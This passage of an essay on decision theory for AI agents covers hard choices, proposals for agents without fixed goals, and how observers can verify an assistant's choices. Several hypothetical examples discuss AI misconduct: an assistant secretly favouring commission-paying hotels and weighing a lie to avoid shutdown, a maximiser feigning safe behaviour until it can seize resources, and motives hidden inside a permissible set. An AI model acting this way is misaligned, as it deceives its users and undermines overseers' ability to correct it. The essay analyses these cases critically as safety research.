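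Wang criticises both Chang and Goodman for ignoring that a capable model can label a choice as hard and explain why. He doubts that models could learn to label hard choices reliably, because few people have the concept of incommensurability and a small group of experts would not represent everyone. A developer could avoid the concept by asking people whether a €10 discount on one option would settle their choice, but their answers would not distinguish incommensurability from uncertainty.

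A practical solution for an assistant may not require working out what happens inside the model. The model could propose weightings, run an ordinary program that compares the trips, and stop if the weightings conflict. The combined system would do what Wang asks of an ensemble. The proposed weightings would be its weak point, since Ford and colleagues found that models' estimates of a person's preferences depend on the form of the question.

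### Asking, picking at random or revising the objectives

Once the assistant finds that its weightings conflict, it can ask the traveller, pick a city at random, or revise its objectives until it has a preference.

In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang wants designers to build machines that recognise hard choices and wait for a person to decide. This suits choosing a holiday, where a question takes little effort to answer and lets the traveller commit herself to an option. Wang objects that a self-driving car that handed every hard choice to its driver would defeat its purpose and could be dangerous. The same applies to automated trading and some medical systems. However, people can sometimes stay in charge of the trade-off without answering every time by deciding in advance, as policymakers do when they choose a rule for distributing livers and let a computer apply it to each organ.

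Picking at random is faster, takes less computation and may be fairer. Chang allows it when options are uncertain, incomparable or vague, but says that two options being on a par never by itself makes it permissible to toss a coin. Her permission for uncertain cases is too broad as it stands, because an assistant that is unsure whether a train will run should still prefer it to the bus if the train has the higher expected utility. Her prohibition concerns only the relation between the options, so outside considerations such as saving time may still justify a coin toss.

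Wang allows a coin toss for a holiday but not for a choice like that of Sartre's student. This distinction seems more useful to a designer because it is often easier to estimate the stakes than to tell whether two options are on a par or merely incomparable, and the ensemble gives the same result in both cases. An assistant that picks at random also needs a rule like Thornley's about offers it has turned down. Otherwise, a series of swaps could leave it worse off.

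For Wang, resolving a hard choice means revising the objectives. The agent must go from having no preference to having one by deliberating, without learning anything new about the options. Deleting the weighting that favours Barcelona would produce a preference, but Wang does not count this as resolving the choice, because the preference has to come from deliberation that changes the agent itself. He claims that no known technology lets AI agents change their objectives as people do, and calls this the resolution problem. Some systems modify their own reward functions, but people design the procedures for doing so and set their purposes.

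Wang assumes this claim without trying to prove it. Its plausibility depends on how closely the process has to resemble a human one. Thagard and Millgram's program DECO already drops goals while reaching a decision, and it could turn a conflict into a preference. But it follows a rule its programmers wrote, which Wang would regard as disqualifying. People didn't design the capacities they use to revise their ends either, but Wang thinks they differ because nobody else's purposes govern how they use those capacities.

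Wang is undecided about whether developers should build agents that can resolve hard choices by changing their own objectives. Such agents might overcome the problems that come from a fixed weighting. If we ever hold AI agents accountable for their choices, he thinks they would need to resolve hard choices, because randomising breaks the link between an agent's internal state and what it does. He acknowledges that most philosophers are sceptical of holding them accountable. But an agent that can change its objectives may come to pursue ones we reject, and its decisions may become harder to explain. A designer could limit these changes, but Wang doubts that the limits would be easy to set. People may also want to make some trade-offs between values themselves.

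Chang's theory suggests a further objection when an assistant acts on someone's behalf, because a commitment creates reasons for whoever makes it. If the assistant committed itself to architecture, it might acquire a reason to prefer Barcelona, but the traveller would not. The case for letting an agent revise its objectives is therefore strongest when there is no time to ask the user, the choice is too serious to settle by a coin toss, and nobody could have chosen the weights beforehand.

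## Proposals for AI agents without a fixed final goal

Wang doubts that any known technology lets an AI agent change its objectives as a person does. Writers on AI have nevertheless proposed agents without a fixed final goal. In one proposal, the agent follows practices such as mathematics, in which how it acts and what it aims at shape each other. In another, the agent consists of parts with different goals. In a third, the agent reasons its way from the values its designer gave it to values of its own.

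### Practices instead of goals

Peli Grietzer argues in *After Orthogonality* (The Gradient, 2026) that rational people don't have goals and that rational AI systems shouldn't have them either. He rejects the idea that an agent aims at a final result whose value we can assess separately from the actions that produce it. In his view, people take part in practices, a term he adapts from the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre. A practice is a network of actions, habits, resources and standards for judging actions, in which actions that meet the standards well tend to lead to more such actions.

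Grietzer's main example is research mathematics, as Terence Tao describes it. Mathematicians value elegant proofs, clear exposition and strong theorems, but Tao thinks the best work also builds on earlier good work and leads to more. A mathematician who tries to do excellent mathematics is therefore also promoting mathematics, and her results improve everyone's grasp of what excellent mathematics is. Grietzer sums this up as "promote x x-ingly". The standard becomes more definite as she works, as it does when an agent specifies a vague end.

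Grietzer also argues that if freedom reliably makes people healthier and more comfortable, this is evidence that freedom is worth valuing for its own sake, because he expects genuine forms of excellence to support one another. Many people who judge acts by their outcomes would instead take it as a sign that freedom is only a means to health and comfort. Grietzer's view fits the way people defend quantum physics by pointing to its applications, without implying that it has no other value. But money also supports health and comfort, and few of us conclude that money is an end, so mutual support can be only part of the case for valuing something for its own sake.

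### Why practices might be natural and effective

The proposal depends on an empirical condition, which Grietzer calls material efficacy. Within a practice, the acts that best meet its standard must also be roughly the ones that do most to promote such acts in future. He claims this only for ordinary circumstances. An exception would be if a billionaire promised $100 billion to mathematical research provided that a leading mathematician did some long division by hand, because the long division would then do more for mathematics than a great theorem.

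He thinks that when the condition holds, people do better by contributing to a practice than by trying to control where it goes. Scientists who wanted only to spread what they believed to be true might use propaganda, bribery and fraud. If they submit research instead, other scientists can reject their mistakes, and the field's direction does not depend on any one person's theory of where it should go.

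Grietzer also argues that this form of agency is natural, by which he means roughly that it is stable, easy to learn and a feasible target for training. When a kind act makes people kinder, its success reinforces kindness, whereas a maximiser that uses other means reinforces those means. He imagines a government that sets up a secret police to protect democracy from agitators and increases their budget whenever they report finding one. The police then have a reason to keep finding agitators, and may come to dominate the government they serve. Similarly, a subroutine that once served an AI's goal could gain enough influence to replace it. He thinks this would be much less likely if every subroutine had to work honestly, or kindly.

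The example is a good argument against secret police, but a careful maximiser of democracy could accept it too. Grietzer agrees, and thinks such a maximiser should probably go back to promoting democracy by democratic means.

### A rule for acting honestly

A mathematician can tell, most of the time, when she is doing mathematics. Honesty and kindness apply to everything an agent does, so Grietzer gives a more explicit rule for them. The agent scores each act *a* by adding two functions:

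$$U(a) = f(\text{honesty of } a) + g(\text{expected honesty of later acts, given } a)$$

Both functions have an upper limit, and the limit on *g* is lower.

Suppose a travel assistant has been favouring hotels that pay commission, and a developer asks whether it has done so. The assistant expects the developer to shut it down permanently if it simply confesses. Let *f* range from 0 to 10 and *g* from 0 to 3.

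| Answer | Honesty now | Later honesty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full confession, followed by shutdown | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Shorter confession, with an offer to log its reasons for every booking | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Lie that keeps it in service for years | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The assistant gives the shorter confession. Without that option, it would confess in full and accept the shutdown. An agent that maximised the total honesty of all its acts would tell the lie, because avoiding the shutdown would let it serve honestly for years.

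Grietzer bases his safety claims on this difference. Developers want AI systems to be transparent, and to be corrigible, meaning that they let people correct them. An AI that maximised its lifetime corrigibility might seize power to stop people from making it less corrigible. A capable system may also find a way around a flat prohibition such as "never lie". An agent that treated transparency as a practice would try to become more transparent, but would not deceive anyone to do so.

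How much protection this gives depends on the limits. With the numbers above, the assistant would never give up more than 3 points of honesty in a single act. But the rule lets it give up 2 points repeatedly, if each time it expects to gain more than that in later honesty. Barrington's rule for small risks has the same weakness.

The rule is also a form of expected-utility maximisation. Grietzer accepts in a note that one can describe his agents this way, though the utility function looks unnatural because it refers to how acts relate to their outcomes. His agent therefore differs from an ordinary maximiser in what it values and how it reasons, but it need not break any of the four axioms.

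### Objections to practices

A maximiser might imitate an agent of this kind. Grietzer thinks that anyone without godlike powers can best influence a practice by contributing excellent work to it. If so, an AI that wanted as many theorems as possible would also begin by writing good papers. It would behave differently only when it became powerful enough to get more theorems by taking over the world's computers, and by then it would be too late for developers to find out. Developers who give an agent wide leeway would therefore have trouble checking whether it was a maximiser.

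The concept of a "practice" may also be too vague to train an AI on. Grietzer asks whether a mathematician is doing mathematics when she picks up a pen, takes the bus to her office or buys amphetamines, and whether an AI is doing mathematics when it opens a programming console or harvests the Earth for computing power. He thinks practices have natural boundaries that would exclude harvesting the Earth, but admits that this is not simple. Every practice also needs outside support, such as money and offices, and an AI devoted to providing that support could do harm elsewhere. His example is an AI marriage therapist on Mars that looks after one couple admirably and strips the Earth for resources to do it better. He relies on general virtues such as kindness and respect to prevent this, so the safety of the design depends on the rule in the previous section and on whoever scores the AI's acts.

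He suggests that a language model could do the scoring, and lists conditions under which training might work:

- Rewarding honest acts makes the agent honest in situations it has not met before.
- Honest acts build up resources for further honesty, so that the agent would not do better by first seeking power in general. Someone who wants to be a great actor could become president of the United States and then ask for leading roles, but she can also start in a regional theatre and improve part by part.
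- For every skill the agent needs, there is some way to improve the skill and its honesty together.
- The trained agent can help to produce a better scorer, and developers can repeat the process.

He does not show that any virtue meets these conditions, and reports no training run.

Bad practices can also sustain themselves. Suppose an assistant becomes skilled at selling travellers insurance they don't need. The sales pay for more training, which makes it better at selling, so good selling leads to more good selling, just as good mathematics leads to more good mathematics. Grietzer concedes that some forms of "anti-excellence" can promote themselves, but he also requires a practice's standard to go along with many smaller things that seem valuable in themselves, as mathematical excellence goes along with clear proofs. This requirement would exclude the insurance selling only if we had already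 judged that fluent, well-informed selling was not valuable. That judgement needs an independent standard, because the causal pattern is the same in both cases.

The design specifies only part of a decision procedure. Its two-part rule selects an act, given a score for each act and a forecast of later acts. Grietzer only hints at how to revise the standards themselves. He thinks an algorithm like PageRank, which rates a web page by the ratings of the pages that link to it, might partly model how broad values emerge from simpler ones that support each other.

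### Parts that bargain

Richard Ngo, who used to work at OpenAI, has different reasons for doubting that advanced AI will have one final goal. He had argued that AI systems would make their goals more systematic as they became more intelligent, until they maximised one simple thing. In *Coalitional agency* he considers that this might not happen, because people may try to prevent it and an AI may want to protect the goals it already has. In 2025 he sketched an agent whose parts keep their separate goals and have to work together.

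The obvious way to combine the parts is to merge their utility functions. According to a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, if several expected-utility maximisers combine into one, then under fairly plausible assumptions its utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs. Ngo thinks this is too inflexible. Suppose a travel assistant with two parts is planning a ten-day holiday. One part gets one unit of utility for each day by the sea, and the other gets one for each day in museums. If the sea has a weight of 0.51 and museums 0.49, ten days by the sea score 5.1 and an even split scores 5, so the museum part gets nothing. With equal weights, every split scores 5, and the smallest discount could give all ten days to one part.

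A coin toss would be a poor way for the parts to decide, because an expected-utility maximiser never prefers a coin toss to both of its possible results, and the part that lost would have good reason to break the agreement. The parts also could not add fairness between them as a new value, since the theorem allows only a sum of what each part wanted beforehand.

This example proves less than it seems to. If each extra day matters less than the one before, so that *n* days are worth √*n*, equal weights do produce an even split. If every day is worth the same, a part has no reason to prefer five days for certain to a 50% chance of ten. Ngo accepted a similar criticism but replied that the merger still fails if bargaining is even slightly less than ideal, because each part gains by misreporting what it wants and the loser gains by defecting.

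Another critic pointed out that, unless the parts act as if they maximised some weighted sum, they could find a different arrangement that was better for each of them. Ngo answered with the example of a marriage. The most consistent arrangement might be for one spouse to make every decision, taking the other's wishes into account. Few people would trust a spouse that far, so both keep some power and accept some waste. This is convincing for marriages, but it applies to an AI only if its parts can act strategically, which Ngo expects of any goal that can learn from experience. A programmer who wrote the parts by hand could make them report truthfully.

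### Markets, auctions and votes

Ngo therefore wants the parts to adopt a decision procedure that is incentive-compatible, meaning that each part does best by following it honestly. His example is two people sharing a cake, where one cuts and the other chooses. The cutter can still sometimes gain by acting strategically. If he knows that the other person only wants the cherry, he can cut a sliver with the cherry on it and keep the rest.

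For a whole agent, he proposes a different mechanism for each of three tasks.

The agent would take its probabilities from the prices in prediction markets where its parts trade. Suppose a share pays 1 if the train runs on time and currently costs 0.7. A part that assigns this a probability of 0.9 buys, because it expects to gain 0.2 per share, and its buying pushes the price up. Parts that predict well grow richer and so have more influence on later prices. The usual alternative is to average the parts' predictions, weighted by their confidence, but then any part can gain influence by overstating its confidence.

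An auction among the agent's parts would decide which plan the agent carries out. Each part would bid for the right to carry out its own plan and collect the resulting reward. There is a single winner because one plan has to control all the pieces of a task that must fit together, such as the flights, hotels and dates of a trip. A part that expects a reward of 6 would expect to lose 2 by paying 8, which discourages it from overselling its plan. One reader objected that a part might still overbid to mislead the others and profit later.

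Voting would settle what the agent values. A market cannot do this, because it needs a later event to show who was right. A train's arrival shows who predicted it correctly, but no event shows which values were right. Ngo favours random ballots, which Toby Newberry and Toby Ord proposed for moral decisions. Under this system, an option with 60 per cent of the votes has a 60 per cent chance of winning. Suppose the part of the agent that wants the sea has 60 per cent of the votes and the part that wants museums has 40 per cent. Each values its own favourite at 10, the other's favourite at 0, and a coastal city with museums at 7. If each votes for its favourite, the sea part gets 6 on average and the museum part gets 4. If both vote for the coastal city, each is certain to get 7, so both have a reason to compromise.

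Unlike Wang's ensemble, which forms no preference when its weightings conflict, this agent always makes a choice. But Ngo acknowledges that once the parts can bargain over their votes, they gain by starting from extreme positions and demanding concessions. For example, the museum part might threaten to vote for a holiday that the sea part hates. The parts' honesty is therefore least assured in the vote, which decides the agent's goals.

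### Results and conjectures about coalitions

Several pieces of this design rest on formal work, including Harsanyi's theorem. Scott Garrabrant and his colleagues have a mathematical model of learning in which traders bet on logical statements, and other researchers have a model in which parts bid to carry out plans. Andrew Critch has shown that expected-utility maximisers with different beliefs should agree to shift influence towards whichever of them predicts better. Ngo takes this as evidence that bargaining would produce something like a prediction market.

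Ngo conjectures that expected-utility maximisers, bargaining under ideal conditions over how to make decisions, would often settle on something like the combination of markets, auctions and votes. He has not proved this or built an agent that combines all three. He calls the work vague and tentative and invites collaborators to make it rigorous.

*Hierarchical Agency*, a post on the same problem, requires any such theory to make a coalition an agent of the same kind as its parts, so that it can join a larger coalition. A theory in which agents vote and the result is a contract fails this test, because a contract is not an agent. Ngo hopes to pass it by treating the market's prices as the coalition's beliefs and the result of the vote as its goals. It is unclear whether such a coalition would behave like an agent over time. A critic in the discussion of his proposal doubted that anyone could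 show that a coalition of competing parts would keep stable goals, one of the main things people want from a powerful AI.

Ngo's design starts with a coalition of parts, each with its own beliefs, goals and share of money and votes, and produces a plan. The coalition's goals change as its parts gain influence or strike bargains, but Ngo does not explain how a part could discover that its own goal was a poor one.

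### Agents that reason about their values

In December 2023, Michele Campolo, an independent researcher, proposed what he calls free agents, which are free in the sense that they can come to disagree with their designers. He asks readers to imagine that it is the year 1500 and they want to build an AI that can tell them that witch hunts are a terrible idea and explain why, although many people around them think the opposite. An AI that copied its values from those people would fail.

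A free agent has a model of the world, in which actions lead from one state to another, and an evaluation, which gives each state a number. It tends to move towards states with higher numbers. Many existing systems work in a similar way, but a free agent also has a workspace, where it can perform mental actions such as loading a piece of information, changing it, storing it or comparing it with another. It learns to use these as it learns its other actions, by trying them and seeing what follows. Some sequences of mental actions improve its plans, and others change the evaluation.

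Suppose a travel assistant initially scores a cheap trip 8 and a quiet trip 3. An assistant with a fixed score, like the one that booked the beach resort, could never revise these scores. A free agent might notice that travellers in cheap, noisy rooms come home exhausted, consider what a holiday is for, and conclude that rest matters more than price. It could then raise the quiet trip's score to 9 and book that trip instead.

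Campolo describes a simple robot to explain how an agent could come to act on a belief such as "rest matters". Such a belief does not automatically affect what the agent does. The robot follows fixed rules of action and stores beliefs about what is important, which at first have no effect. A monitor compares what the robot does with what it believes to be important. When the two conflict, the monitor saves a better action for that situation, makes the robot take it the next time, and then overwrites the old rule. In his example, the robot acquires the belief that yellow is the most important colour and ends up wearing yellow shoes. To get a free agent, he would replace the programmers' rules for forming such beliefs with reasoning that the agent has learned.

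A designer still has to build the monitor, and Campolo grants that an agent with such a mechanism would not be completely free. One reader objected that the proposal only moves the problem, since developers would now have to find a safe way of learning values instead of a safe utility function. Campolo replied that one could fit a single fixed utility function to the whole process, as one can to any behaviour, but that a description in which the values change might be more useful. That is a fair point about description, but the reader's safety objection still stands, because somebody has to choose the initial evaluation, the mental actions and the monitor.

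His most concrete suggestion uses a language model, which is trained to reduce a loss function, a measure of how far its outputs are from what its developers want. A person tells the model what its loss function is, asks which loss function would produce a more moral model, trains a new model with the answer, and repeats the process. The person still supplies the instruction to be moral, so the process develops that aim rather than discovering it.

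### Whether free agents would agree

Two free agents that start with different evaluations may or may not end up with the same values. In a simple model, which is not Campolo's, this depends on whether their starting values affect which reasons they find. Suppose each agent repeatedly moves its value for quiet halfway towards the value its reasoning supports, and one starts at 9 and the other at 1. If good reasoning supports 6 for both, they move to 7.5 and 3.5, then to 6.75 and 4.75, and the gap halves each time. But if an agent that already values quiet finds only reasons that support 10, and one that doesn't finds only reasons that support 0, they move to 9.5 and 0.5 and keep drifting apart.

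Free agents will converge only if their reasoning leads to similar conclusions wherever it starts, and if those conclusions can override their initial values. They also need surroundings in which they can learn to reason. Campolo notes that an agent in a very simple world would gain nothing by reasoning and would keep acting on its first evaluation. Upbringing could also corrupt an agent's reasoning, as it does for his character Alfred, who grows up in a cult that controls what he reads and how he learns to think.

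Campolo expects some convergence but doesn't know how much. In August 2025 he published a bolder post titled *With enough knowledge, any conscious agent acts morally*, though he called it speculative. He also points to moral progress over the centuries as evidence that values do not change at random. A critic replied that people in every age would describe their own changes as progress. People in a world that had grown more oppressive, for example, might congratulate themselves on being more loyal to their families and countries than ever.

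The agents would also need evidence about what is good. Campolo accepts that human moral intuitions might be the most reliable evidence available. In 1500, many of those intuitions favoured witch hunts, so an agent would have to use some intuitions to correct others, without its designer telling it which ones to trust. People have managed this, which suggests it is possible, but they took centuries and still disagree.

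He suggests testing for convergence by giving agents different starting values and surroundings, then comparing the results. An experimenter could ask a language model to give moral scores to a set of sentences, prompt it to reflect, ask again, and look for changes that come from its reasoning and not from the wording of the prompt. The 2023 proposal includes no code or results. A post from April 2026 is titled *Language models know what matters and the foundations of ethics better than you*.

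This design lists the agent's components but leaves the agent to learn the most important step, the reasoning that changes the evaluation. The other two designs specify more of that step. Campolo sees it as an advantage that a criminal would find such an agent hard to redirect, because its values would rest on mutually supporting beliefs. For the same reason, a well-meaning developer would find it hard to correct the agent if it reasoned badly.

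### Whether such agents would stay as they are

An agent without a fixed final goal might turn into an ordinary maximiser as it becomes more capable. Anna Salamon discusses this in *Is “VNM-agent” one of several options*. A VNM-agent (von Neumann–Morgenstern agent) is an expected-utility maximiser whose utility function never changes. Salamon suspects that this kind of agent is only one of several patterns that can be self-reinforcing. An agent that thinks it ought to maximise may get better at maximising, and the same may happen with an agent that models itself on something else.

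Salamon's tentative example is an economy, which fits Ngo's proposal well. An economy has no fixed utility function, because people's influence on it changes as they gain and lose money. It also violates the independence axiom. Suppose hoteliers spend heavily to prepare for a festival that may not take place. If it doesn't, they have less money left, so the chance of a festival has changed what the economy produces without one. Yet economies grow more capable over time. Salamon admits that she has no mathematical account of how an economy protects itself from thieves and armies, but says she also has none of how a maximiser keeps its own parts from taking over.

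In the discussion of her post, Steven Byrnes doubts that an agent's concern for the future must displace its wish to act virtuously. An honest agent, like Bales's AI training a successor, would judge any change to itself by its present values, so it has reason to stay honest. This supports Grietzer but is a problem for Campolo, whose agent must accept changes that its present values may oppose.

Byrnes also warns that, other things being equal, agents that care only about the distant future will affect it more than agents that also care about how they act. One reply in the discussion is that a single-minded agent may benefit from creating others with broader interests. For example, an AI that cared only about one branch of mathematics might make more progress by creating researchers who loved mathematics in general, because they would need less supervision.

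Conversely, Byrnes points out that an agent that only wanted to be virtuous might build a ruthless maximiser, by accident or because its idea of virtue allowed it. For example, a travel assistant that dealt honestly with every customer could hand the search for fares to a program that optimised only for price.

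## What an observer can infer from choices

Verification is an outside observer's check that a choice, or the reasoning behind it, meets a stated standard. A traveller whose assistant has booked a trip can usually see the options and the booking, but not the assistant's reasoning. What she can verify then depends on how much the assistant has published about its rule and its numbers, and on what she is willing to assume.

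### Recomputing a published calculation

The assistant's choices are easiest to verify when it maximises expected utility and publishes its probabilities and utilities. In the earlier example, the train had a 0.9 chance of arriving early (utility 8), and the bus had a utility of 7. Anyone could recompute the train's expected utility of 7.2 and confirm that the assistant was right to book it. If the assistant had booked the bus, the same calculation would have shown that this was a mistake.

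The assistant has to publish its rule as well. A rule that avoids the worst result would favour the bus, whose worst result is 7, over the train, whose worst result is 0. Helzner (2026), in *Measuring AI Decision Quality*, argues that we don't know what an assessment measures until someone states the standard. His example is software that decides which insurance claims need a specialist. An expert who thinks a recommendation looks right may be relying on local habit, and a score for matching past decisions measures only agreement with whatever produced them.

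Recomputation checks the arithmetic but not the inputs. As Helzner says, a system can be consistent with its standard and still be wrong about the probabilities or the utilities. If the railway cancels three trains in ten, the train's expected utility is only 0.7 × 8 = 5.6, less than the bus's 7, so the assistant chose the worse option even though its arithmetic was correct. An observer who also sees what happens afterwards can test the probabilities. If the assistant gives each of a hundred trains a 0.1 chance of cancellation and thirty of them don't run, bad luck is not a plausible explanation. Such a record can't show whether the slow but certain bus is worth 7 to this traveller, though she may be able to judge that herself. Recomputation would also miss a flight that the assistant never considered.

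An assistant could even book the train out of habit and then publish whatever numbers make the train come out ahead. To prevent this, it could commit to its utilities and its way of estimating probabilities before it sees the options. An observer can also, as Helzner recommends, change the inputs and watch the choice to find out whether a system responds to the quantities that are supposed to matter. If the assistant keeps booking the train when the chance of an early arrival falls below 0.875, where the bus becomes the better choice, it is not using the numbers it publishes.

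### Judgement within the permissible set

Many decision rules can allow more than one option, and the options a rule allows are called the permissible set. For example, an assistant might score Lisbon 8 for low cost and 5 for architecture, score Barcelona 5 for low cost and 8 for architecture, and accept any weight on cost from 0.45 to 0.55. Under Levi's rule, it may book any city that comes first on at least one of those weights. It may therefore book Lisbon or Barcelona, but not Leeds, which scores 4 on both criteria and never comes first.

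| Weight on cost | Lisbon | Barcelona | Leeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 6.35 | 6.65 | 4 |
| 0.50 | 6.50 | 6.50 | 4 |
| 0.55 | 6.65 | 6.35 | 4 |

If the assistant publishes all this and then books Leeds, an observer can prove that it broke its rule, since Leeds comes last under every permissible weight. If it books Lisbon, the observer can confirm that the rule allowed Lisbon, but it would also have allowed Barcelona. The assistant settled on Lisbon using additional judgement that its published information did not determine. An observer who recomputes the results can therefore detect any choice outside the permissible set, but cannot assess how the assistant chose among the options within it.

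How much of the choice an observer can check depends on the range of weights the assistant accepts. If it accepted only weights from 0.52 to 0.55, Lisbon would be the only permissible city and an observer could check the whole choice. A designer who wants checkable software therefore has a reason to state a narrow range, even if the traveller's own values are not that precise. But choosing the range then takes judgement that an observer can't check by recomputing the choice, because the recomputation takes the range as given.

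Wide weights have the opposite drawback, because they let an assistant hide a bad motive. Suppose hotels in Lisbon pay it a commission, so it books Lisbon whenever Lisbon is permissible, and every booking passes the check. Over many bookings the pattern may reveal the motive, but only if the assistant has also published how it picks within the permissible set. If it claims to toss a fair coin, the chance of it booking Lisbon twenty times out of twenty is about one in a million. If it claims only to use its judgement, twenty Lisbon bookings could equally come from a settled view that money matters slightly more.

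A record of past offers can also make the permissible set smaller. Suppose the assistant holds a discounted Lisbon trip, swaps it for Barcelona, and then swaps Barcelona for Lisbon at full price. An observer who checks each swap separately will find both permissible. But the second swap violates Thornley's policy of never choosing an option worse than one already turned down, because the assistant had given up the same Lisbon trip at a lower price. An observer who kept the record of offers can prove the violation.

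### Revealed-preference tests

Most agents, including most people, do not publish their scores or weights. Economists have long tried to infer preferences from purchases instead, an approach called revealed preference. If a buyer chooses one bundle of goods when she could have afforded another, they infer that she likes the first at least as much. If the other bundle would have left her with money to spare, they infer that she likes the first more, because she could have bought the second and something extra.

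Suppose a hotel night costs the traveller €100 in spring and a restaurant dinner €50, and she buys four nights and two dinners for €500. In autumn the two prices are swapped, and she buys two nights and four dinners, again for €500. Each bundle would have cost only €400 in the season when she bought the other, so in spring she revealed a preference for the spring bundle, and in autumn she revealed the opposite. No utility function on which more is better can fit both purchases.

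Now suppose she buys two nights and six dinners in spring, and six nights and two dinners in autumn. Each bundle costs €500 when she buys it and would have cost €700 in the other season. She couldn't afford the other bundle in either season, so the purchases don't conflict.

A finite record of prices and purchases contains a conflict if there is a chain of bundles in which each is revealed to be at least as good as the next, but the buyer chose the last when the first would have cost less. In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved that if the record contains no conflict, there is a utility function that every purchase maximises within its budget. The function can be chosen to rise with the amount of each good and have no increasing returns. A computer can check a long record for conflicts quickly.

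Passing the test shows that some utility function fits the purchases. It does not show that the buyer used one, or which one, since many functions usually fit the same record. If prices stay the same and the traveller spends more on each trip than on the last, she will pass whatever she buys, because she could not have afforded any later bundle on an earlier trip. The test is informative only when budgets overlap as the spring and autumn ones do.

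The test also cannot detect incomplete preferences. As Wang points out, revealed-preference theory assumes completeness, so every purchase counts as a preference or as indifference. A traveller who couldn't rank the bundles she could afford in spring, and picked one at random, might still pass the test.

A failed test is just as hard to interpret when the agent deliberates about its ends. The traveller may have discovered over the summer that she cares about food. If so, her purchases conflict because her ends changed, and each may have been sensible when she made it. An observer could allow for this by splitting the record in August and testing each part separately. But if the observer may split the record wherever there is a conflict, every record passes, because a single purchase never conflicts with itself. To tell a change of ends from inconsistency, the observer needs evidence other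 than the purchases.

### Why every behaviour fits some utility function

Afriat's test concerns purchases whose results are certain. Choices between gambles can conflict with expected utility in further ways. Suppose the traveller chooses a certain €30 voucher over a 0.8 chance of a €40 one. Later she chooses a 0.2 chance of the €40 voucher over a 0.25 chance of the €30 one. If getting nothing has a utility of 0, the first choice implies that *u*(30) is greater than 0.8 × *u*(40). The second implies that 0.2 × *u*(40) is greater than 0.25 × *u*(30). Multiplying this by 4 gives the reverse of the first inequality, so no utility function over vouchers fits both choices.

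Her choices can be defended by describing the outcomes more finely. Getting nothing after refusing a sure €30 is more annoying than getting nothing after a long shot, so it can be given a utility of −20 rather than 0, while the vouchers have utilities of 30 and 40. The first gamble is then worth 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × (−20) = 28, less than the certain 30. The later gambles are worth 8 and 7.5, so taking the sure €30 first and then gambling on the €40 voucher both maximise expected utility.

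That is a plausible account of regret, but the same method can make any behaviour count as utility maximisation. If utility can depend on the whole history of what the agent has seen and done, we can assign 1 to every act the agent would in fact take in its circumstances and 0 to every other act. Whatever the agent does then maximises its utility. Even the academic who pays the dean $60 to end up with the job offer she started with maximises her utility if she values going round in a circle. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* similarly argues that an agent's behaviour is always consistent with coherent preferences, because its utility function could rate the complete history that occurred above all others.

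Rohin Shah concluded that fitting a utility function does not make an agent goal-directed, because all behaviour fits one and much of it has no goal. A reply, *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, accepts that this argument is technically sound but says it overlooks an important connection between coherence and goals. An observer can draw such a connection only by limiting what utility may depend on.

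An observer can learn more from an assistant's choices when there are limits on what its utility may depend on. Suppose an assistant chooses between two hotels on ten occasions, and no two hotels cost the same. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible patterns of choice. If utility may depend on the whole history, all 1,024 patterns fit, so the observer learns nothing from finding a utility function that fits. If utility may depend only on price, and must either always fall or always rise as the price goes up, only two patterns fit: always choosing the cheaper hotel, or always choosing the more expensive one. A match is then informative, because the other 1,022 patterns would have ruled out such a utility function, and the observer can use it to predict the assistant's next choice.

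One natural limit is to let utility depend only on final outcomes. The academic then fails, because she ends up with the same offer and $60 less, and nobody who likes money would prefer that to keeping the offer and the $60. But this limit rules out agents we may want. Grietzer's honest assistant values how it acts as well as what follows, and would accept being shut down rather than lie. An observer who allowed only final outcomes would have to call its confession a mistake or invent some further outcome it was pursuing.

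Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, limit the function by simplicity instead. They work with small simulated worlds in which an agent moves between states, and a policy is a rule that gives an act for each state. A reward function is sparse if it rewards only some moves and leaves the rest at roughly zero. They count a policy as goal-directed to the extent that someone is more likely to arrive at it by optimising for a random sparse reward than by choosing acts at random:

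$$G(\pi) = \frac{P(\pi \mid \text{optimising a sparse reward})}{P(\pi \mid \text{random acts})}$$

Calculating this directly would take a lot of work, so they generate equal numbers of policies by each method and train a classifier to predict which method produced a given policy. If the classifier gives a probability of 0.8 that a policy came from optimising, the policy's *G* is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4.

In worlds with ten states and four possible acts, the most useful clue to how goal-directed a policy was was whether it stayed in the same state. Policies that scored as more goal-directed stayed put less often and could reach more of the other states. Xu and Rivera also retrained a language model on mathematics problems, grading every token in some versions and only one or ten random tokens in others. A classifier trained on one set of problems could roughly tell the versions apart on another set.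 This experiment is weaker evidence because grading fewer tokens is only loosely like having a goal, and because the classifier used the model's internal activity, which an observer of choices cannot see.

The simulated worlds show that a limited function can separate purposeful from random behaviour, but the limit is an assumption about what goals are like. A traveller who cares a little about price, food, quiet, architecture and a dozen other things has a dense reward function, so she might score as less goal-directed than someone who only wants to get to the beach.

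### Three explanations of one booking

Even a sensible limit on utility does not settle whether a particular choice expressed a preference. Wang lists three explanations for a traveller choosing Lisbon over Barcelona. She may simply prefer Lisbon, she may be unable to rank the two and have picked Lisbon arbitrarily, or she may have found the choice hard at first and then come to prefer Lisbon by deliberating. She books the same ticket in each case, so a system that learns her values from her bookings may infer a definite exchange rate between money and architecture that she has never had.

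Wang adds that choice behaviour alone cannot clearly distinguish incommensurable options from equal ones or from options the chooser is unsure about. This is plainly right for a single choice, but a series of choices can reveal somewhat more, particularly if the observer repeats the choice with €10 off the price of the Barcelona trip.

| Explanation | Same prices, repeated | Barcelona €10 cheaper |
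|---|---|---|
| Clearly prefers Lisbon | Lisbon every time | Lisbon every time |
| Cannot rank them, picks at random | some of each | some of each |
| Indifferent, picks at random | some of each | Barcelona every time |
| Came to prefer Lisbon by deliberating | some of each before, Lisbon afterwards | Lisbon afterwards, if the preference is firm |

Repeated choices can distinguish indifference from an inability to rank, as long as the chooser picks at random. They fail if she habitually picks the first city listed, because that looks like a preference. Like the small-improvement test, repeated choices can't distinguish an inability to rank from uncertainty.

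A preference that comes from deliberation is the hardest to identify, because after deliberating the traveller behaves exactly like someone who preferred Lisbon all along. The observer would need to have watched her before she deliberated, and to rule out that she had learned something new about Lisbon.

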